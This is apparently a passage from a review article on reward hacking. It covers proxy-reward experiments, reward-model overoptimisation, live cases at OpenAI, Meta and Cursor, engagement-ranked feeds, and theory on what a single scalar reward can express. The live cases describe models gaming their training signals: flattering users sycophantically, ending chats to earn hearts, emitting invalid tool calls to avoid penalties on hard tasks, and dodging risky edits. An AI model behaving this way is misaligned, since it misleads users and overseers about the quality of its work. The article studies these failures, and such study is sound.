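None of this shows how often reward hacking happens or how bad it gets. A proxy is hackable if it ranks just one pair of policies wrongly, and training may never come near those policies. Skalse and colleagues note that a policy that solved climate change would score badly on a dishwashing reward and very well on what people want, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find one. In the milder case of the cleaning robot, full training on the hackable proxy leads it to clean the attic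 and the bedroom every day, which is worth 2 of a possible 3 points. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive, and a later section discusses the alternative it proposes.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each proxy and scored the resulting agents with a separate true reward.

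| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | – |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
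| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In the clearest case, self-driving cars join a motorway from a slip road. People want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars smoothly, but networks above a certain size learned to stop them on the slip road and never let them merge. The average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the average journey took much longer.

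Such a sudden change is hard to predict from smaller networks, because networks below the threshold behave well. The correlation between the two rewards isn't a reliable warning either. Pan and colleagues found that this correlation was positive for most of their proxies, including some that led to reward hacking.

Four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded survival with as little shooting as possible, while the true reward was points scored. Larger networks flew more skilfully and passed more checkpoints, so they scored more points. Pan and colleagues also report results from longer training, another way to optimise harder. With a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, the proxy and true rewards both rose at first, but then the true reward fell.

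The count of five failures depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the epidemic task, the larger network brought in restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward also includes the political cost of acting before people can see the danger. In the insulin task, the larger network reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was the total cost to a patient with little money. A different patient might prefer the "hacked" policy. The researchers also designed all nine proxies to be faulty, so five failures out of nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewards fail.

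### Why the curve turns, and when to stop

Karwowski and colleagues also represent policies as points to explain why the true reward often rises before it falls. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face, it can't go further in that direction, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

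An invented example illustrates this in two dimensions. An agent spends $a$ hours on one activity and $b$ hours on another, up to 9 hours in total. The true reward is $a + 2b$ and the proxy is $2a + b$. Starting from $(a, b) = (0, 0)$, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to increase $a$ by two hours for every hour added to $b$, which reaches the 9-hour limit at $(6, 3)$. The proxy is then 15 and the true reward is 12. The agent can still raise the proxy by moving hours from the second activity to the first, until it reaches $(9, 0)$. There the proxy is 18, but the true reward has fallen to 9.

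Each new face bends the path again, and the proxy gains less per unit of distance after each bend. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Training should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_2(\pi_{i+1}) - J_2(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_2 \rVert$$

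where $\eta_i$ is the list of visit counts for policy $\pi_i$ and $\lVert R_2 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, leaving out any part that can't affect the ranking of policies. On the left is the proxy's gain per unit of distance. When it falls below the threshold, some true reward within the allowed angle would get worse if training continued.

In the two-activity case, the angle is about 37 degrees and the threshold is 1.34. The proxy reward rises by 2.24 per unit of distance on the first leg and only 0.71 on the second, so the rule stops at $(6, 3)$, just before the true reward falls. But the designer knows only the angle, and if the proxy had been exactly right, stopping there would have lost 3 of a possible 18 points.

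Karwowski and colleagues tested small grid worlds, random decision problems and tree-shaped ones, pairing each true reward with proxies that mixed it with a second, random reward. The true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Early stopping prevented all of these falls, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem.

Harder optimisation therefore did no harm in about four cases out of five, and stopping early in those cases could only lose reward. That share depends on how the researchers sampled their problems, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The researchers could calculate the angle because they had both rewards, but a designer would have to estimate it, perhaps from expert judgements of some policies. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee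 no longer holds and the rule may do no better than ordinary training. The visit counts also take a lot of computation in large problems.

### How much optimisation can a reward model support?

For language models, the proxy is often a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones. It can be accurate on the kinds of answer it learned from and wrong on others. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a language model towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and whose scores can depend mostly on superficial signs of quality. The survey adds that these answers are no longer what people wanted but still look good to the evaluator, so the result seldom looks like a collapse.

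Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, and checked the results with the gold model. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

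The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then peaked and declined. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the reference policy, here the model before this training. The decline was gentler with larger reward models and more training data. Reinforcement learning needed a larger divergence than best-of-$n$ to produce both the gains and the decline.

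Larger language models did not over-optimise more. They started with better scores and gained less, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same, and the gold score peaked at a similar divergence. This differs from what Pan and colleagues found with larger networks, possibly because Gao and colleagues compared models at equal divergence, whereas nothing in the traffic task stopped a larger network from moving much further from its starting behaviour.

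Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, report. Their own study fills a gap that Gao and colleagues left, namely how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

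$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data and $K$ is the allowed divergence.

The formula is based on choosing the best item from a random sample. If answer quality is normally distributed, the best of $n$ answers beats the average by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$, and picking it produces a divergence of about $\log n$. A divergence of $K$ can therefore bring a gain of at most order $\sqrt{K}$. The data also limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different answers, and even perfect use of the data can't do better than finding the best of those. Optimising further therefore brings no more gain once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$.

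The benefit of extra data therefore grows slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 3,000 to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 8.0 to 12.6 and $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 25%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula in a larger version of the 2022 set-up. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than the alternatives tested, with both best-of-$n$ and a second optimisation method.

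The theory also includes cases where more optimisation does no harm. For any divergence budget, Aouad and colleagues can construct a data set and a proxy whose gain stays within a constant factor of the limit. The true reward therefore falls because of errors in a particular proxy, and with a better proxy it can level off instead. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches a compatible result in an economic model. Training on human feedback raises welfare when the objective is stable and matches what people want, but can amplify the error when the learned reward departs from true quality.

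Developers can use the formula to roughly set the divergence budget from the amount of data they have. Its derivation assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so comparing two answers gives no information about any others, although real reward models do generalise. The experiments, like those in 2022, used another reward model's score as the true reward, and that model may share some of the proxies' mistakes about what people like.

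## What has gone wrong in live systems that optimised a proxy?

A live product has no gold model to check its proxy against, but it does get feedback from users, who press a thumbs-up button, leave a heart, keep or delete a piece of code, or reply to a post. Companies like to train on these signals because they come from the people the product is meant to serve. The signals are still proxies, so Goodhart's law applies to them too.

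In the cases below, OpenAI, Meta and Cursor used reinforcement learning. Twitter and YouTube ranked posts and videos by predicted reactions, a simpler method with a similar weakness.

### Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT

OpenAI wants ChatGPT's answers to be useful and honest. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them whether or not they are right.

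OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check.

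A weighted sum can come to favour a different answer in this way even if the original term is unchanged. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer's total is 0.4 points higher. At a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer's total is 0.2 points higher. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account gives no weights.

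The updated model did more than flatter. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Most of the checks before release had looked encouraging. In one, an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a random group of users and compared their behaviour with that of a group using the old one. Users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' unease.

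OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users complained right away. When one of them jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the flattery on giving heavy weight to exchanges that users had liked, while OpenAI says that several changes may have contributed. Neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal.

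OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and began adding tests for sycophancy to its pre-launch checks. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the March version it had restored was also too sycophantic. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. Commercial pressure also remained, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

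### Hearts in Meta's chatbot

Meta ran a similar experiment and published figures in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to make its chatbot more satisfying to users while keeping it helpful and safe. Their signal was the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. They trained a reward model to predict the probability that an answer would get a heart, and added the model's score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety.

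Meta had reasons to trust this proxy. When the share of answers with hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. In a test on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts, so the test couldn't show what would happen once it did.

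The researchers then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tried each on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained for hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight also began to end conversations for no reason, and in some it said goodbye at every turn. People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model had learned this association, so training on its score produced goodbyes in conversations that weren't over.

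Han and colleagues found this by reading answers and counting words. The A/B test alone would have favoured the worst-affected version, because it measured hearts. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the 28% rise amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, compared with about 2,080 extra messages per 100,000 containing "bye".

The researchers judged that the version with a weight of 0.1 struck the better balance, but its gain in hearts is less certain than the other version's. It is only just statistically significant ($p = 0.034$), and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

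### A coding model retrained every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer, which edits files and runs commands for programmers. In 2026 the company was retraining Composer on live use so that users would be happy with its work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it on a set of test tasks. If performance hasn't declined significantly, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

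To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a request in an exact format, called a tool call. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data, so an invalid call never received a negative reward. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

A simple scoring rule, again invented, shows why. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1 point. If a task has success probability $p$, a real attempt has an expected reward of

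$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

A broken call also fails, but if training ignores it, it effectively scores 0. Broken calls therefore have a higher expected reward than real attempts whenever $p$ is below 0.5. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples, so they score −1 and no real attempt has a lower expected reward.

Another fault was that part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward function to stop the decline.

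This is harder to correct than broken calls because a question is sometimes the right response. Under the invented scoring rule, a question with no penalty is better than an attempt whenever $p$ is below 0.5. With a penalty of 0.6 points, it is better only when $p$ is below 0.2. To set the penalty, somebody has to decide how much a programmer's time and patience are worth. Jackson and colleagues don't say how Cursor's new reward handles this.

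Cursor reports that, in its own A/B tests of an improved Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first figure may count only edits that Composer made, in which case it would also rise if the model avoided difficult edits.

### A style reward and a plague of goblins

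Some harmless habits reveal a flaw in the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that was meant to make ChatGPT sound playful when users selected a "Nerdy" personality. The reward also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same task.

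Users complained that GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into its verbal habits and found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. After the habit became more obvious in a later model, the company searched live traffic and found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy answers used the word nearly 80 times as often as other answers.

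The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions of creatures rose by almost the same proportion in training samples without it. OpenAI thinks that answers containing creature words also entered the data for later training, which made the mentions more frequent. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which showed the same tendency to mention goblins. The company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them.

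### Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Social networks optimised proxies for what people want long before chatbots did. Twitter's users presumably want to see posts they will be glad to have read, but Twitter ranked posts by predicted engagement. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explains the core of the formula, which the company published in 2023:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i P_i$$

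Here $P_i$ is the predicted probability that a user will respond to a post with a given action, such as a like or a reply, and $w_i$ is the weight of that action. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a personal website, lists a weight of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. On those figures, a 1% chance of a reply counted as much as a 27% chance of a like, and the reply weight applied to angry replies too. Predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", also had a high weight.

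The models learn from past data to predict reactions, and the software sorts posts by the resulting score. This isn't reinforcement learning, because the software doesn't try to maximise a return over a whole run. But if the list of reactions leaves out something users care about, the ranking will neglect it, as a policy trained on an incomplete reward would.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in the peer-reviewed journal PNAS Nexus in 2025) is an audit by outside researchers that showed what this does to a Twitter feed. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered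 questions about all the tweets in random order.

The ranking selected tweets that were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. After reading the selected tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents. They rated the selected tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the selected political tweets 0.18 lower. Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranking kept people on the platform for longer.

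Milli and colleagues also tested a fix, re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A platform might do better because it could choose from far more than 20 tweets. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the audit covers only what each person's feed contained at one time.

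In 2026, X (formerly Twitter) still described its score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

### From clicks to watch time to satisfaction

YouTube did change its target. It says its recommendation system aims to find videos that people want to watch and that give them value. It counts a click as one sign of this, but in 2011 it realised that people don't always watch the videos they click on. For example, someone looking for highlights of a tennis match might click on several videos of fans talking about it before finding the match itself.

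YouTube wanted to stop video makers from gaming its system with misleading thumbnails, an executive explained in Digital Trends' *YouTube’s ‘Time Watched’ signal was implemented because of misleading thumbnail previews*. In 2012 it added watch time to its recommendations, and the number of views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube accepted the loss because it believed viewers would get more value.

But people also spend hours on videos they later regret watching. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. A model predicts the ratings of people who don't answer. Fortune (2019) reports that YouTube says it changed to a "focus on satisfaction" in 2016.

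Satisfaction is also an incomplete proxy. Arab News reported concerns that recommending the most gratifying videos could trap people in bubbles of misinformation. YouTube gives the example of viewers who are very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. It now uses human evaluators to train models that identify misleading videos, and recommends those videos less. After it introduced this policy for borderline content in 2019, US viewers spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. This is YouTube's own figure, but it shows the company accepting a large drop in its original proxy and repeatedly revising its target.

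### Reactions that nobody records

In a simulator, a designer can score every run. In a live system, the data usually include only the reactions that users happen to give, and only the examples that engineers keep. Training then estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{recorded}]$$

where $R$ is the reward a case would have received if somebody had scored it. This can be very different from the average over all cases. It is especially unreliable when the policy can influence what gets recorded, as Composer did with its broken tool calls.

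At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a reward model on data that labelled every chatbot answer without a heart as 0. People rarely send hearts for help with something like a tax form, so the data probably barely distinguished a clear explanation from a useless one. People also rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, so the reward model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering such examples out of the data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

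Predicting the missing reactions doesn't fully solve the problem. YouTube checks its predicted ratings against survey answers it kept out of training, but this measures accuracy only for people who answer surveys, who may differ from those who don't.

### Harm that comes after the rating

Users give a thumbs-up to a single answer, usually soon after reading it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the April update, acknowledges that the company relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer that contributes to a bad decision a month later, after the rating has entered the training data.

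The most serious reports concern mental health. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show that the thumbs signal caused the harm, since the April update was live for only a few days and there is no comparison group. But they do show that ratings of single answers can miss this kind of harm.

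The same article describes a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or troubled people use it more, but the finding is still a reason to be cautious about treating users' daily return as a sign of success.

Increasing a proxy in the short term can also reduce it in the long term. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Presumably such videos attracted viewers at first but gave them less reason to come back. A later section covers how to choose measures that capture long-term effects.

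Some harm falls on people who never use the product and so never give feedback. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI reported reward hacking by its own agents that had reached outside systems.

### Users change, and A/B tests can miss it

People adapt to a live system. Video makers changed their thumbnails when YouTube rewarded clicks. On Twitter, according to Milli and colleagues, people may learn to write more of what the ranking promotes, and they are more likely to follow accounts that it shows them. Over time, the ranking therefore also affects the chronological feed that the researchers used for comparison, so their audit could understate the ranking's full effect. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) presents a theoretical model of this feedback loop between ranking and behaviour.

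The evidence that such effects last is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on political hostility between two weeks and three months after it began. The experiment compared users whose feeds were ranked differently, but both groups saw posts from the same population of writers. If the ranking had changed what everyone wrote, both groups would have seen the change, and the comparison, like an ordinary A/B test, would not have detected it.

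An A/B test is a weak check on a model if it measures success by the same proxy the model was trained on. OpenAI says the results it looks at include thumbs ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on such a test even if its advice has become worse. The test can still reveal faults that annoy users immediately, but it adds little protection against faults that users enjoy.

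### Do real users expose what a simulator would miss?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes hacks easier to catch. In a simulator, a model that exploits a flaw just gets a higher score. Real programmers trying to finish their work respond badly when the model doesn't help, so Cursor can use each hack as a bug report to repair its reward. Simulated users are also a poor substitute for real ones, so live training can correct mistakes that a simulator would introduce.

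Some of the evidence supports them. Within two days, the public found a fault in GPT-4o that OpenAI's formal evaluations had missed. Users' complaints also started the investigation that uncovered the goblins.

However, people complain only if they notice a fault and dislike it. A programmer soon finds out that a command didn't run, but someone told that their business plan is brilliant may have no complaint, and the users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the flattering version. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but in each of these cases the reward failed to capture that.

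Developers can also notice faults in a simulator. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a later model in simulated coding sessions. The team watched for unexpected habits and found that the model had started to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to ignore every tool except the terminal. They added rewards to discourage such behaviour as it appeared. Cursor also discovered the falling number of edits in live use through monitoring, and in both settings the company had to look at more than the reward to find the problem.

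## Can a single reward number per step express what people want?

Each of these companies trained on a reward that differed from what it wanted. Some could have chosen a better reward, as Cursor did when it began to penalise broken tool calls. But for some aims, there may be no reward that matches, however carefully the designer works.

In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received at each step. Whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out.

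### The case for one number and the case against

In *Reward is enough*, Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind (Silver et al., 2021) later went further and argued that intelligence itself can arise from maximising a reward. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. The game-playing program AlphaZero received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end, yet it learned openings, endgames and how to balance attack with defence. On this view, a designer doesn't need a separate objective for each ability, because a capable agent will develop whatever abilities its one goal requires. Silver and colleagues add that a single number can represent weighted combinations of aims and an aversion to risk.

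*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) distinguishes its claim from the reward hypothesis, a difference that matters for anyone deploying a system. In one of its examples, an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects ends up inventing technology and founding a company to get more. That would be impressive evidence of intelligence, but probably not what anyone wanted. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, compare this example to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity to make paperclips.

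Vamplew and colleagues want agents to receive a list of rewards, one for each objective. They consider this the more general case, because a single reward is a list with one entry. They also argue that an agent that receives only the total reward has to learn again when its owners' priorities change, while one that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately. The second agent can also report which trade-off it made, so that people can review and correct it. Vamplew and colleagues don't expect anyone to specify the right trade-off at the first attempt, since even moral philosophers disagree about what matters.

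These advantages would remain even if a perfect single reward existed, because somebody would still have to find it. The biological part of the argument is weaker. Vamplew and colleagues note that the brain values food more as hunger rises, so there is no fixed exchange rate between food and water. A single reward function can represent this too, because it takes the state as an input, and the state can include how hungry the animal is.

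### What does it mean to express a task?

Suppose first that the task is to follow one fixed, deterministic policy, which prescribes a single action in each state. Some reward always makes that policy optimal. The designer can give 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other, so the policy earns 0 and no policy can earn more.

But a designer who can fill in that table already knows what to do in every situation and has little need for a learning system. The method also fails for policies that have to be random. For example, no standard reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if that mixture is optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

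The standard reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the latest step. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) discusses a 2021 theorem about what such rewards can express. In the theorem, a designer sorts all deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and wants every acceptable policy to earn more than every unacceptable one. The theorem shows that for some ways of sorting the policies, no Markovian reward does this.

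Consider a robot that passes through two corridors, one after the other. It may keep left in both or keep right in both, but it must not switch. Writing L for left and R for right, its expected returns satisfy

$$J(LL) + J(RR) = J(LR) + J(RL)$$

since each side of the equation contains the reward for each choice in each corridor exactly once. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones.

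*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a stricter test, in which a task is a ranking of all policies and the reward has to reproduce the whole ranking. Training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so a reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. This is a good reason to consider more than the best policy, but the test, like the definition of hackability, counts a single misranked pair as a failure.

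### Only weighted sums survive

Suppose a designer has several reward functions, $R_1$ to $R_k$, and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns, $J_1$ to $J_k$. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markovian reward reproduces this ranking, then a weighted sum does:

$$R(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s, a)$$

A cleverer formula can't do anything that weights can't. Four natural rules therefore have no matching reward, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy already meets:

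- Maximise the first objective, and use the second only to break ties.
- Rank each policy by its worst objective.
- Count how many objectives reach a set threshold.
- Maximise one objective once another has reached a threshold.

The delivery robot from the first section shows why the second rule fails. Route A scored (10, 0) for punctuality and care, and route C scored (0, 10). If the robot tosses a coin each morning to choose between them, it averages (5, 5). An owner who ranks policies by the lower of the two averages prefers the coin toss, which scores 5, to either route alone, which scores 0. But under any reward, the expected return of the coin toss is halfway between the returns of A and C, so it can't be higher than both.

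The general proof, like the theorem on hackable rewards, relies on expected return being linear in a policy's visit counts. The returns $J_1$ to $J_k$ are all linear in these counts, so if the new return depends on the policy only through them, it has to be a weighted sum of them. Skalse and Abate compare this result to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, in which a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

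A designer who puts safety strictly first could approximate that priority in a single reward by giving safety a very large weight, and the resulting policy might be close to the intended one. Skalse and Abate leave open how bad such an approximation can get. The next section covers algorithms that work with several objectives directly.

### When the right choice depends on past rewards

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a simple example of a goal that depends on the past. A player randomly receives 0 or 1 point, then chooses whether to take 1 more. Always taking the extra point gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Taking it only after receiving 0 always gives a total of exactly 1. The second strategy is better if the goal deducts more than 2 points from the average for each unit of variance.

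That strategy requires the player to remember the first result. With a Markovian reward, however, there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state. If the state doesn't record the first result, no such reward can make the second strategy the only best one.

The past also matters to risk-averse people, because how much they already have can affect whether a gamble is worth taking. Most would prefer a guaranteed $900,000 to a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth more on average. Economists describe this with a concave utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A designer might hope to capture this risk aversion with a new reward whose return is a concave function of the old return.

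Taking the square root of each reward doesn't work. Ignoring discounting, a run that earns 16 points at once would score 4, while a run that earns 4 points four times would score 8, even though both total 16. Skalse and Abate prove that nothing else works either. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the returns of a run under two Markovian rewards. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the two returns rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then

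$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$, with $b$ positive. The new return is only a stretched or shifted copy of the old one, which leaves every choice between gambles as it was. This rules out the logarithmic, exponential, power and quadratic utilities that economists commonly use.

The proof uses runs made up of only two kinds of step. With a discount factor of 0.5, successive steps carry weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Depending on where steps of the first kind occur, their total weight can be any number from 0 to 2, much as binary digits can represent any number. Larger discount factors also allow every total from 0 up to their maximum. Infinitely many runs can therefore balance good steps against bad ones to give exactly the same return, and the new reward has to preserve all those ties. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem holds for discount factors below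 0.5, but designers typically use at least 0.9.

In Silver and colleagues' set-up, the next reward can depend on the whole history of a run, so rewards don't have to be Markovian. Their claim that a single number can represent risk aversion therefore doesn't necessarily contradict this result.

### Can memory repair the reward?

A reward that depends on history is easy to define. If $u(h)$ is the utility of everything that has happened so far, the designer can pay the agent for each change in it:

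$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by the new step $t$. Over a run, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole run minus the utility of the empty history. For example, if utility is the square root of total points, earning 7 points gives a reward of about 2.65 when the previous total is 0, but only 1 when it is 9.

The reward may depend on every detail of the past. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that an agent or observer with limited memory may then be unable to calculate it. Often a summary of the past is enough, and adding it to the state makes the reward Markovian again. In the corridor example, the summary is the side the robot chose first. In the square-root example, it is the running total, plus the current discount if there is one. Abel and Ho describe 2025 work by Ávila Pires and others that adds a running "stock" to the state,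 which allows goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

A reward machine does the same for tasks with several stages. It is a small set of stages with rules for moving between them. The reward depends on the latest step and on the current stage, which records how far the agent has got. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an agent in a simulated office earns 1, 2 and 10 points for three sub-tasks, but only if it completes them in order.

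An ordinary reward machine needs someone to supply a function that identifies which events have just happened. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that ordinary reward machines also produce fixed numbers, so they can't represent rewards that vary by chance, and extends them to handle such rewards. A larger state also generally means the agent has more to learn.

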